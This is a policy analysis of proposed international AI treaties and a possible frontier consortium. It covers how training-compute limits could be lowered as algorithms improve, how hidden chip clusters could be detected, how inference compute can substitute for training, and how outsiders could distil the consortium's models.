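A draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil, which is a prohibition rather than a consortium plan, would start with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The text states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but it includes no voting rule for changing the limit. An international agency, which members would negotiate later, would eventually take over the job.

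If delegates review the limit once a year, a limit that is right on the day they meet will be too high for the rest of the year. To keep it safe until the next meeting, they must divide it by the progress they expect over the year, which makes it too strict at first. If they expected 60-fold progress, they would start the year with a limit of one sixtieth of the compute they consider safe.

Intelsat for AGI could act much faster. Forethought's draft treaty lets the organisation change the limit as people learn more about AI and as algorithms improve, and sets no timetable, formula or notice period. Even if the United States could lower the limit with its own votes, it could not enforce the new one alone, because under the draft, enforcement and rulings on a country's good standing are both major decisions that need a two-thirds vote.

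The draft also leaves unclear whether a new limit would bind non-members. The note about changing the limit appears in the list of members' obligations, while the definition of good standing repeats the figure of 10²⁷ FLOP without that note. If the organisation lowered the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP, a non-member that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could argue that it was still in good standing.

Of the three, only MIRI's prohibition has an emergency procedure. The technical body's Director-General can make changes under it, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. Scher and colleagues require only a small number of governments to agree to a change so that the agreement can respond quickly.

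This procedure suits a sudden discovery. If someone published a method as important as the transformer, the Director-General could immediately lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But if the United States or China then vetoed the change, the old limit would return after a month even though the method would still be public. A safer rule would keep an emergency cut in force until the council voted to reverse it.

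### When the monopolist sets its rivals' limit

A consortium that sells access to its models would gain customers whenever it lowered the limit for everyone else. It would also have the best evidence about new training methods, and much of that evidence would be secret. If it announced that a discovery required cutting the limit tenfold, outsiders could not tell whether it was acting to protect the public or to protect its revenue.

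Publishing the evidence would settle the question but could help secret projects, as could a public list of forbidden methods. The consortium could instead show its evidence in confidence to an independent panel with no financial interest in the result, and let the panel decide.

An automatic formula would remove much of the conflict of interest and make planning easier. If the limit started at 10²⁷ FLOP and was divided by 5 each year, a company planning a run 18 months ahead would know it could use up to about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the founders would have to agree on a yearly rate when the evidence supports anything from 2 to 60 or more, and a formula can't respond to a breakthrough. If the rate depended on a measurement, companies and the consortium would both have a reason to influence it.

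A published schedule that an independent panel can correct is probably the most workable arrangement. The limit would fall moderately every month or quarter, and the panel could speed up or slow the decline after each set of reference runs. Cuts to the limit could take effect at once, while increases could require wider agreement.

### Models trained before a cut

MIRI's exemption for models that predate the agreement would also make sense for models trained legally before a later cut, if the authority lowers the limit only because methods have improved. An old model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP does not become more capable when someone learns to match it with 10²⁶. If the authority estimates the rate of improvement correctly, the strongest old model is no more capable than the strongest new model allowed under the lower limit.

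Further training can change this. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much reinforcement learning can add to models with similar pretraining. MIRI's separate cap on post-training would also have to fall as post-training methods improved. Otherwise, companies with large old models could keep strengthening them in ways that newcomers could not match.

Infrequent cuts can also encourage developers to rush. If the limit falls tenfold every January, a company that finishes its run in December can use ten times as much compute as one that finishes a few weeks later with nearly the same methods. If the same reduction were spread over monthly cuts, the earlier company could use only about 20 per cent more, which would remove most of the reason to rush.

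Large runs usually take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. At a rate of 10, the limit would fall by more than half during a four-month run. The fairest rule would apply the limit in force when the run began, provided the developer did not switch to newer methods partway through.

None of this helps if the authority lowers the limit because it discovers the original was too high. The models already trained under that limit would then be the danger, and because nobody can verify their deletion, the authority would have to control who runs them.

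### Restricting research instead

Slowing algorithmic progress is another way to keep a limit effective. If restrictions on research reduced g from 10 to 1.5, the limit would take 17 years instead of three to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues make the fullest case for lowering the limit over time, as part of the prohibition they propose. They argue that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so a government that limits only one lets capabilities grow through the other. Even if algorithms become only three times as efficient each year, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks to a third of its size each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

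They also worry that unexpected progress, such as another invention like the transformer or a shift away from deep learning, could undo years of careful limits.

The restrictions would cover research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. They could later extend to other approaches to AI. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would continue. *The Closing Window* likewise concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

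Patel and Han's results suggest that such restrictions would be hard to keep narrow. Better data accounted for more of the efficiency gains than better models did, so a ban on new algorithms alone might miss the larger source of progress. But filtering web pages and removing duplicates are routine tasks that help harmless models too. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, which can tolerate more poor data.

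Besides the lost research, a broad ban would give up the savings that more efficient training brings to hospitals and universities building their own models. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and imposing costs on industry. They hope the research rules can be narrow enough to do little damage outside AI.

A more basic objection is that these limits would restrict freedom of inquiry. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that international oversight, narrow rules and transparency would reduce the danger. They also argue that a race to superintelligence could give far more power to a few people. That argument is weaker for a consortium, which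 would itself concentrate power while forbidding outsiders to do the same research.

Verification is harder for research than for large training runs. MIRI's draft relies partly on interviews with researchers, but *The Closing Window* warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments may also keep inspectors out of classified programmes, so even a country with no secret AI research could struggle to prove that it has none.

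A leak of the consortium's own research could also force a sudden cut in the limit. If the consortium's scientists were two years ahead of outsiders and methods improved tenfold a year, a leak could make outside training 100 times more efficient at once, and the authority would need to cut the limit a hundredfold. A consortium therefore needs an emergency procedure for lowering the limit, even if its restrictions on outside research work perfectly.

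Research restrictions would also become much less effective once AI could do the research. Interviews and staff lists help inspectors find teams of people, but a company with a sufficiently capable model could run thousands of experiments with very few employees. Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find just by testing different data sets. To prevent such automated research, inspectors would have to monitor how companies use their existing models as well as how they train new ones.

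## How low a limit can be enforced

An authority can enforce a compute limit only if it can find the computers that could be used to exceed it. A developer who wants to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year needs a very large data centre. As the authority lowers the limit to keep up with better methods, developers can exceed it with smaller computers, so inspectors have to watch more buildings and more owners. Eventually they cannot watch them all, and any lower limit would restrain only developers who choose to obey it.

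### Turning a total into a rate

Inspectors who find an undeclared computer can count its chips but cannot see how many FLOP it has performed. The draft prohibition by Scher and colleagues therefore limits the computing speed anyone may have outside monitored facilities, so that reaching the forbidden total of FLOP outside them would take too long.

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half of that, so 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

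- 10²² FLOP takes 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100 times as long, or two years.

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore secretly carry out a run that needs approval, but would find it impractical to reach the forbidden range.

The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, and requires its owner to keep it in a declared facility. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Three eight-chip servers in one building would be covered. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters, and would then have to update a register of them at least every 90 days.

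Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. They also doubted that governments could enforce a much lower limit. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They admit that even a limit of 16 is likely to be challenging to enforce, but they might have to lower it to eight. That would double the times to about two weeks and four years.

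The limit would have to fall further as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to keep the same two-year margin. The same reduction would be needed in 14 months if the compute fell tenfold a year, and in eight months if it fell 60-fold.

### Where enforcement breaks down

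Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements, none of them specifically for a consortium, and asked how small a facility could become before enforcement failed. They divide the task into three problems:

- **Preventing escape:** stopping forbidden work on chips in monitored facilities.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities.
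- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They define an enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or equivalent facility size, at which a policy stops solving its problem. They find no clear breaking point for preventing escape, because inspectors can monitor each chip and, if in doubt, cut the power. Acquisition also remains manageable while only a handful of factories make the chips, since governments could halt production as a last resort. A lower threshold might eventually let a country make adequate chips in a secret factory, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

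Detection fails first. A smaller facility leaves fewer traces and resembles many more ordinary buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
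| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 chips can be identified by its cooling equipment. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A facility with 100 chips is harder to identify because it fits inside a 12-metre container and its cooling units look like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

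The evidence for a breaking point near 10,000 is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test of a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

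The summary *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that governments could probably enforce a pause as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed MIRI assumes, that many chips perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ is therefore above the threshold for a one-year run, while 10²⁵ is far below it. A hidden facility of 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's own limit of 10²⁴ in little more than a day.

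This conclusion assumes that nobody deliberately hides the facility. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than any of the proposed limits. They also cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Even after further tracing, they expect around a million to remain unaccounted for.

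### Searching with a government's help

A government searching its own territory has many more options than one watching from abroad by satellite. It can require owners to report their chips, examine sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. It can also check electricity records, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect these to reveal little about small sites, because millions of American businesses use about as much power as a 100-chip facility.

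Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, because electricity records also show when customers use power. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, so they would be conspicuous in a house. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, but most use far less at night. In a sample of buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 per cent had a load nearly as steady as a computing cluster's.

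Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. BC Hydro compared the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. The precedent is only partly relevant, because a cluster whose owner pays for its power leaves no gap between the two figures.

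A cluster inside a much larger electricity user, such as a factory, would be harder to notice, and inspectors would have to visit in person. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip cluster. If there were 131 such clusters, about 2,600 random inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within two years. If there were 13, the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year, fewer than the 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out. By the same arithmetic, it would require about 112,000 a year if there were only one.

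Random inspection therefore works best while a forbidden run still needs many small clusters. As methods improve and a run needs fewer clusters, inspectors have fewer chances to find one.

Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. The results are most useful to a government looking for private offenders, and offer little reassurance to a rival that suspects the government itself. Consortium members would need to give foreign inspectors access to the records and the sites to avoid relying on each other's word.

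### How long a limit could last

A limit's useful life depends on how soon a cluster that inspectors cannot find, or do not look for, could produce a model with the reserved abilities. Suppose the consortium wants to reserve whatever a run of 10²⁷ FLOP can produce today. The formula for lowering a limit also gives the number of years until a one-year run on a given cluster is enough, if C₁ is the FLOP that the cluster can perform in a year:

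t = log(10²⁷ ÷ C₁) ÷ log g

Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. At g = 10, t is log(2,000) ÷ log(10), or 3.3 years. The table shows how long it would take before such a run could begin on clusters of various sizes, and the run itself would add another year:

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²³ | 19 years | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
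| 100 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 14 years | 5.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 years | 13 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The lowest rate, a 50 per cent improvement a year, represents a world that restricts AI research. Parshall uses the same figure for a regime like MIRI's. The other three rates cover the range of estimates in *The Closing Window*.

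The bottom row shows when satellites alone might stop being enough to enforce the limit, if Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point is right. Without research restrictions, that would happen within about a year even at the slowest rate. The top row shows when a cluster that MIRI's rule leaves unmonitored would be enough to reach the reserved frontier. Between those dates, enforcement would depend on domestic searches and records of who owns the chips.

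These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The chips use 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, and run all year without interruption.
- The cluster has enough memory for the model.
- The developer trains a new model from the beginning, on one cluster.
- The developer knows the best current methods, and they work as well on a small run as on a large one.
- Efficiency improves at a constant rate.

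The fourth assumption probably makes the dates too early, because companies keep many methods secret and some techniques help mainly large runs. The fifth is doubtful at the high end, since nobody has shown that 60-fold yearly gains can continue for long. But a developer who started with a strong open-weight model might need much less compute than the table assumes.

The dates also depend on the choice of 10²⁷ FLOP. If 10²⁶ is enough today, every date comes two years sooner at a threefold annual rate and one year sooner at a tenfold annual rate.

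The floor may also be higher than the table suggests because training can be spread over many sites. MIRI's rule forbids this, but inspectors who found one small cluster might not be able to tell that it was part of a larger operation. If such training works well, the combined capacity of all the unmonitored clusters matters as well as the size of the largest.

### Tracking chips before they disperse

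Governments could enforce a lower limit by monitoring more chips. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), recommend tracking chips from production through resale instead of searching for data centres. They point out that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so many existing buildings could house several thousand chips. Mauricio Baker and colleagues similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that recording each chip's movements and rewarding or protecting whistleblowers could work even if developers used many small clusters.

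*The Closing Window* suggests building tamper-resistant location reporting into new chips, so that a chip would stop working if its owner disabled the reporting. It also suggests limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

These measures are much less effective for chips that have already been sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Some of those chips may be in large, visible data centres, but their sales records are unreliable.

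Even a very successful search for chips could miss enough to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the world had 20.2 million chips, the search would miss about 300,000. If those were as fast as H100s, together they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under six weeks.

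A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that a Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

Memory limits make small clusters less useful. MIRI originally limited only their computing speed and connections, but later added a cap of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This restricts the size of model an unmonitored cluster can hold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) predicts that, with the cap, secretly training a frontier-scale model on such clusters would cost nearly twice as much and take five times as many clusters. The prediction comes from a simulator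 that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

MIRI expects such an operation to need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, so someone would probably report it. A report would become less likely as methods improved, because a smaller operation would then be enough and fewer people would have to keep the secret.

Early consolidation addresses the existing stock of chips most directly. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version in which governments would declare and consolidate data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those of more than 10,000 within another 30. Inspectors could start with the easiest sites to find, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

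## Inference-time compute

A limit on training compute restricts how developers make a model, but people can improve a finished model's performance by using more compute to run it. A company barred from training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could lawfully use ten times that amount on inference. The extra compute might give its model abilities that the limit was meant to reserve for the consortium.

### How running a model buys capability

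Longer reasoning is the most familiar method. In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps it break a problem into parts and catch its mistakes. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on certain science and mathematics tests, a model of similar scale without this kind of reasoning would need ten times as much training compute to do equally well.

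A developer can also have a model attempt the same task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 500. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a program that runs the code or checks the proof. They don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

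Many copies of a model can also divide up a large project among themselves. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives a simple example of a developer that spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training a model and another 10²⁶ on running it. The developer could double the output by running twice as many copies, or by doubling the training compute and leaving the inference compute unchanged. Either choice brings the total to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a training limit of 10²⁶ would allow only the first.

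Finally, developers can feed a model's output back into training. The model reasons at length, the developer trains it to reach the same answers directly, and the improved model then reasons from a better starting point. The resulting model may look like any other lawful model unless the counting rule includes the compute used to generate training data. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for regulation depend crucially on whether new inference compute mainly serves customers or goes into this kind of training. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies are running such a loop, but found that the preconditions exist, because generating long chains of reasoning is rapidly becoming cheaper.

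### How much training compute inference can replace

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson examined five techniques for trading training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can cut one by about a factor of ten, usually by increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Villalobos and Atkinson found a much wider range for tasks whose answers a computer can check with little computation, where a million times more inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

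Ruiloba Portilla, on a MIRI fellowship, tested whether the rule still holds for newer models, including reasoning models. The study grouped public test results by the models' estimated training compute and the number of tokens they produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

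| Evidence | Increase in inference | Increase in training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, typical technique | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated attempts at programming problems | About 30 times | 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers that are cheap to check | Up to a million times | Up to 1,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14 times as many tokens | About 10 times |
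| Ruiloba Portilla, reasoning over long documents | About 10 times as many tokens | About 10 times |

Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate for the science questions as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The increase in FLOP may be even smaller, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, as in a common recipe for efficient training, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters as the larger one. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take about 4.6 times as many FLOP. This correction is rough because many companies depart from that recipe.

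How well inference compute substitutes for training compute also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token budget. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service agents. This is only one pair of models, but Ruiloba Portilla finds more broadly that larger models tend to benefit more from extra tokens on harder tests. For the difficult work that a consortium would most want to reserve, inference may therefore be a poor substitute for training.

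Scores also stop rising after a certain number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found this plateau in models from every half-year of releases, although newer models generally kept improving up to larger token budgets. This weakens one of Ord's worries, that enough inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Even if the rate for the science questions held across that gap, the smaller model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens (14.4³) and would probably reach a plateau first.

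However, the study measured only single runs, not repeated attempts with selection, where Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest savings. Some AI research can be done through such repeated attempts. A model can try thousands of changes to a training program and keep the fastest version, because a computer can time each one. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that a permitted model could not do reserved work of this kind.

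### A cap on computing speed

Aguirre's plan, which has no consortium, would cap inference directly. It would limit the total computation behind an answer to 10²⁷ FLOP and a system's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A consortium could apply the same speed cap to outsiders and reserve anything faster for itself.

Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* defines a system's speed as the compute used to produce its next output, divided by the time since its last one. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster. Companies would report systems above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Connected clusters of that size would send usage data to a remote "governor" and need its regular permission to keep running. The chips could help enforce the cap by connecting only to chips on an approved list.

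To see what the cap allows, take a model with 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP:

10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 250 million tokens per second

People read about 240 words a minute, or roughly five tokens per second, so the cap would allow 50 million copies to write at human reading speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, which would reduce the number to about 7 million. Clusters rarely reach their peak speed when generating text, so the table also shows what happens if the chips achieve a tenth of it:

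| | Copies at 5 tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at full speed | 50 million | 7.1 million |
| Chips at a tenth of full speed | 5 million | 710,000 |

By comparison, Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Limiting an outsider to 10,000 copies at 35 tokens per second would require a cap about 700 times lower, at 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That equals about 140 H100s at full speed, so the lower cap would affect a great many ordinary businesses. Aguirre's proposed cap, which he designed to prevent runaway superintelligence, would do little to stop an outsider from automating AI research with many copies of permitted models.

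The cap on total compute adds some protection. A team of agents running at the top speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days if every step of its project built on the earlier ones, and sooner once its training is counted. An inspector would have to trace which steps depended on which.

How much the cap would affect ordinary users depends on what counts as one system. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, seven times the cap. If it ran one model for millions of customers and the whole cluster counted as one system, Anthropic would have to turn most of them away. Counting each conversation as its own system would avoid this, but a team of a million agents would then count as a million systems. A better rule would add together the compute of only those copies that affect one another's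 work. But agents can communicate through a shared file or an email, and Aguirre's method would treat copies as connected whenever there was doubt.

A fixed speed cap would also loosen as hardware improved. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each FLOP/s therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6). If that continued for three years, a system at the cap could do more than five times as much work.

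FLOP/s doesn't capture this improvement because chips often wait for data while generating text. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips for inference using an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. An authority could base its cap on a similar index, but the index would be harder to explain than FLOP/s and need frequent revision.

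In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), enough for 150 systems at Aguirre's cap. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run.

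### A lower training limit

Instead of restricting inference, an authority could set the training limit low enough to allow for it:

outside limit = T ÷ E

T is the training compute at which a model gains the reserved ability in ordinary use, and E is the increase in training compute that extra inference can replace. If T is 10²⁷ FLOP, Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates would give these limits:

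| How an outsider might use inference | E | Outside limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One technique, such as longer reasoning | 10 | 10²⁶ |
| Several techniques together | 100 | 10²⁵ |
| Very many attempts at tasks that are cheap to check | 1,000 | 10²⁴ |

Inspectors would measure only training, so people could run lawful models as much as they liked without monitoring. In return, users would have weaker new models that need more tokens for the same work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year across 3,208 models from 86 providers, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens.

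The authority must also avoid allowing for inference gains twice. If it estimated T from tests in which models reasoned at length, T already includes some of the gain. Estimates of algorithmic progress that compare finished models also include some of it. Ruiloba Portilla recommends that training limits account for inference gains but does not propose new figures.

### Tests at the maximum budget

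An authority that uses a capability definition would need to test models with much more inference compute than customers normally use. Suppose outsiders are barred from having any model that can complete at least 40 per cent of a set of AI-research tasks. A new model completes 20 per cent with 10,000 tokens per task, 35 per cent with 100,000, 46 per cent with 1 million and 48 per cent with 10 million. Tests at only the two lower budgets would clear the model for outsiders, although it belongs in the reserved frontier. Evaluators would also have to test repeated attempts and teams of agents, and classify the model by its best result.

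The computing required would be modest. For the model with 200 billion active parameters, 200 tasks at 10 million tokens each would take 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A hundred attempts at each task would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, still less than a thousandth of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Where experts have to judge the results, their time would cost more than the compute.

Deciding what counts as the maximum is harder. A system at Aguirre's speed cap performs almost 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, so evaluators could not give every task as much compute as a determined outsider might use on a single task. They would have to extrapolate from smaller budgets, and performance that plateaus with today's methods might rise again when someone finds a better way to use the tokens.

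The budget also needs a margin for falling costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that although people pay for inference every time they use it, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though another way of averaging the data gives 27. At those rates, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $14,000 to $37,000 next year. A small company might soon be able to afford a test budget that only a large one could match today.

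Ordinary users would pay little for the tests, but they might lose access to a model that is harmless at any budget they can afford. The authority could let a company offer such a model online with a limit on each customer's tokens. This limit would not work for open weights, because whoever downloads the model decides how long to run it.

### Monitoring large deployments

Inspectors could instead watch how companies run their models. Company records would show which models were running, on how many chips and for whom. *Keep the Future Human* would let inspectors collect usage data without direct access to models or customers' data. That protects privacy, but inspectors couldn't distinguish a million customer-service conversations from a million copies of a model doing AI research unless they examined the work or relied on software to classify it. Checking only that chips ran approved models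 would avoid reading anyone's conversations, but people would need permission before running a model they had modified.

Aguirre expects most buyers of consumer hardware to be largely unaffected, but the reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s still allows a lot of unreported activity. At full speed, a cluster just below the threshold could run about 71,000 copies of the model in the worked example, each generating 35 tokens per second. At a tenth of full speed, it could run about 7,100.

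Monitoring would also have to cover how AI companies use their own models, because a rule that covered only public services would miss the use most likely to speed up AI research. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to reserve the most expensive ways of running a model for internal use or a few customers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures researchers' use by what it would cost at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

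### Acting before training

*The Closing Window*, which is about a prohibition, argues that governments should stop a catastrophically dangerous model from being trained because containing it afterwards is much harder. Barnett includes in this category models that could substantially help build a dangerous successor, even if they could not cause a catastrophe themselves.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so even the 16 H100s that MIRI's rule leaves unmonitored could hold the largest open-weight models. At a tenth of full speed, those chips could run about 110 copies of the model in the worked example at 35 tokens per second. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite searches reliable for finding sites about 600 times larger.

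*The Closing Window* warns that even with tamper-proof logs, someone might recover a model's parameters from physical signals from the chips. This would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the developer has the hardware. Governments could monitor the developer and watch for leaks, but a copy might have leaked before they began. If the developer had published the model, governments might have no effective way to stop people from running it.

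Inference scaling makes the danger from small clusters less immediate in one respect. If a harmful project needed 10²⁴ FLOP of inference, it would take 16 H100s two years at full speed. Barnett acknowledges that dangerous amounts of inference may be practical only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But if better models and methods cut the compute needed tenfold in a year, the same 16 chips could then finish the project in about ten weeks.

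These arguments favour limiting what outsiders can train, with the limit low enough that a permitted model remains safe even with the most inference compute anyone could realistically give it. Users could then run permitted models freely, which Barnett thinks would make restrictions easier to accept. If the limit is too high, governments may have to monitor even small clusters to control what people run.

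A training limit would not cover the models a consortium trains itself, so from the day training began, the consortium would also need to control every chip that held a copy of them.

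## Distillation and fine-tuning of the consortium's models

Outsiders can acquire a model's abilities even if the consortium guards every chip that holds the model's parameters. They can pay to use the model and train their own on its answers, a method called distillation. If the consortium has published the parameters, outsiders can also download the model and fine-tune it. Either method can take so little compute that a limit on new training runs hardly affects it.

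### How sharing benefits gives outsiders a teacher

Intelsat for AGI would let countries in good standing pay to use some of its models, which would give outsiders the access they need for distillation. A company in one of these countries could send a model several hundred thousand questions, save the answers and train its own model on them.

Forethought's draft treaty does not forbid distilling or fine-tuning the consortium's models. A country loses its good standing if it trains a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission or commits cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Training a distilled model can take a hundred thousand times less compute than that limit, and the draft's test for the ability to automate AI research applies only to training runs above the limit.

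Under the draft treaty, releasing a model's parameters is a major decision that needs a two-thirds vote. The treaty's stated purpose includes building "secure" AI, defined partly as models that "cannot realistically be altered into models that are not safe". Nobody has shown how to guarantee this for a model that anyone can download. Read strictly, the draft would therefore keep the project from releasing the parameters of any model that would be dangerous without its safeguards.

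### DeepSeek's distilled models

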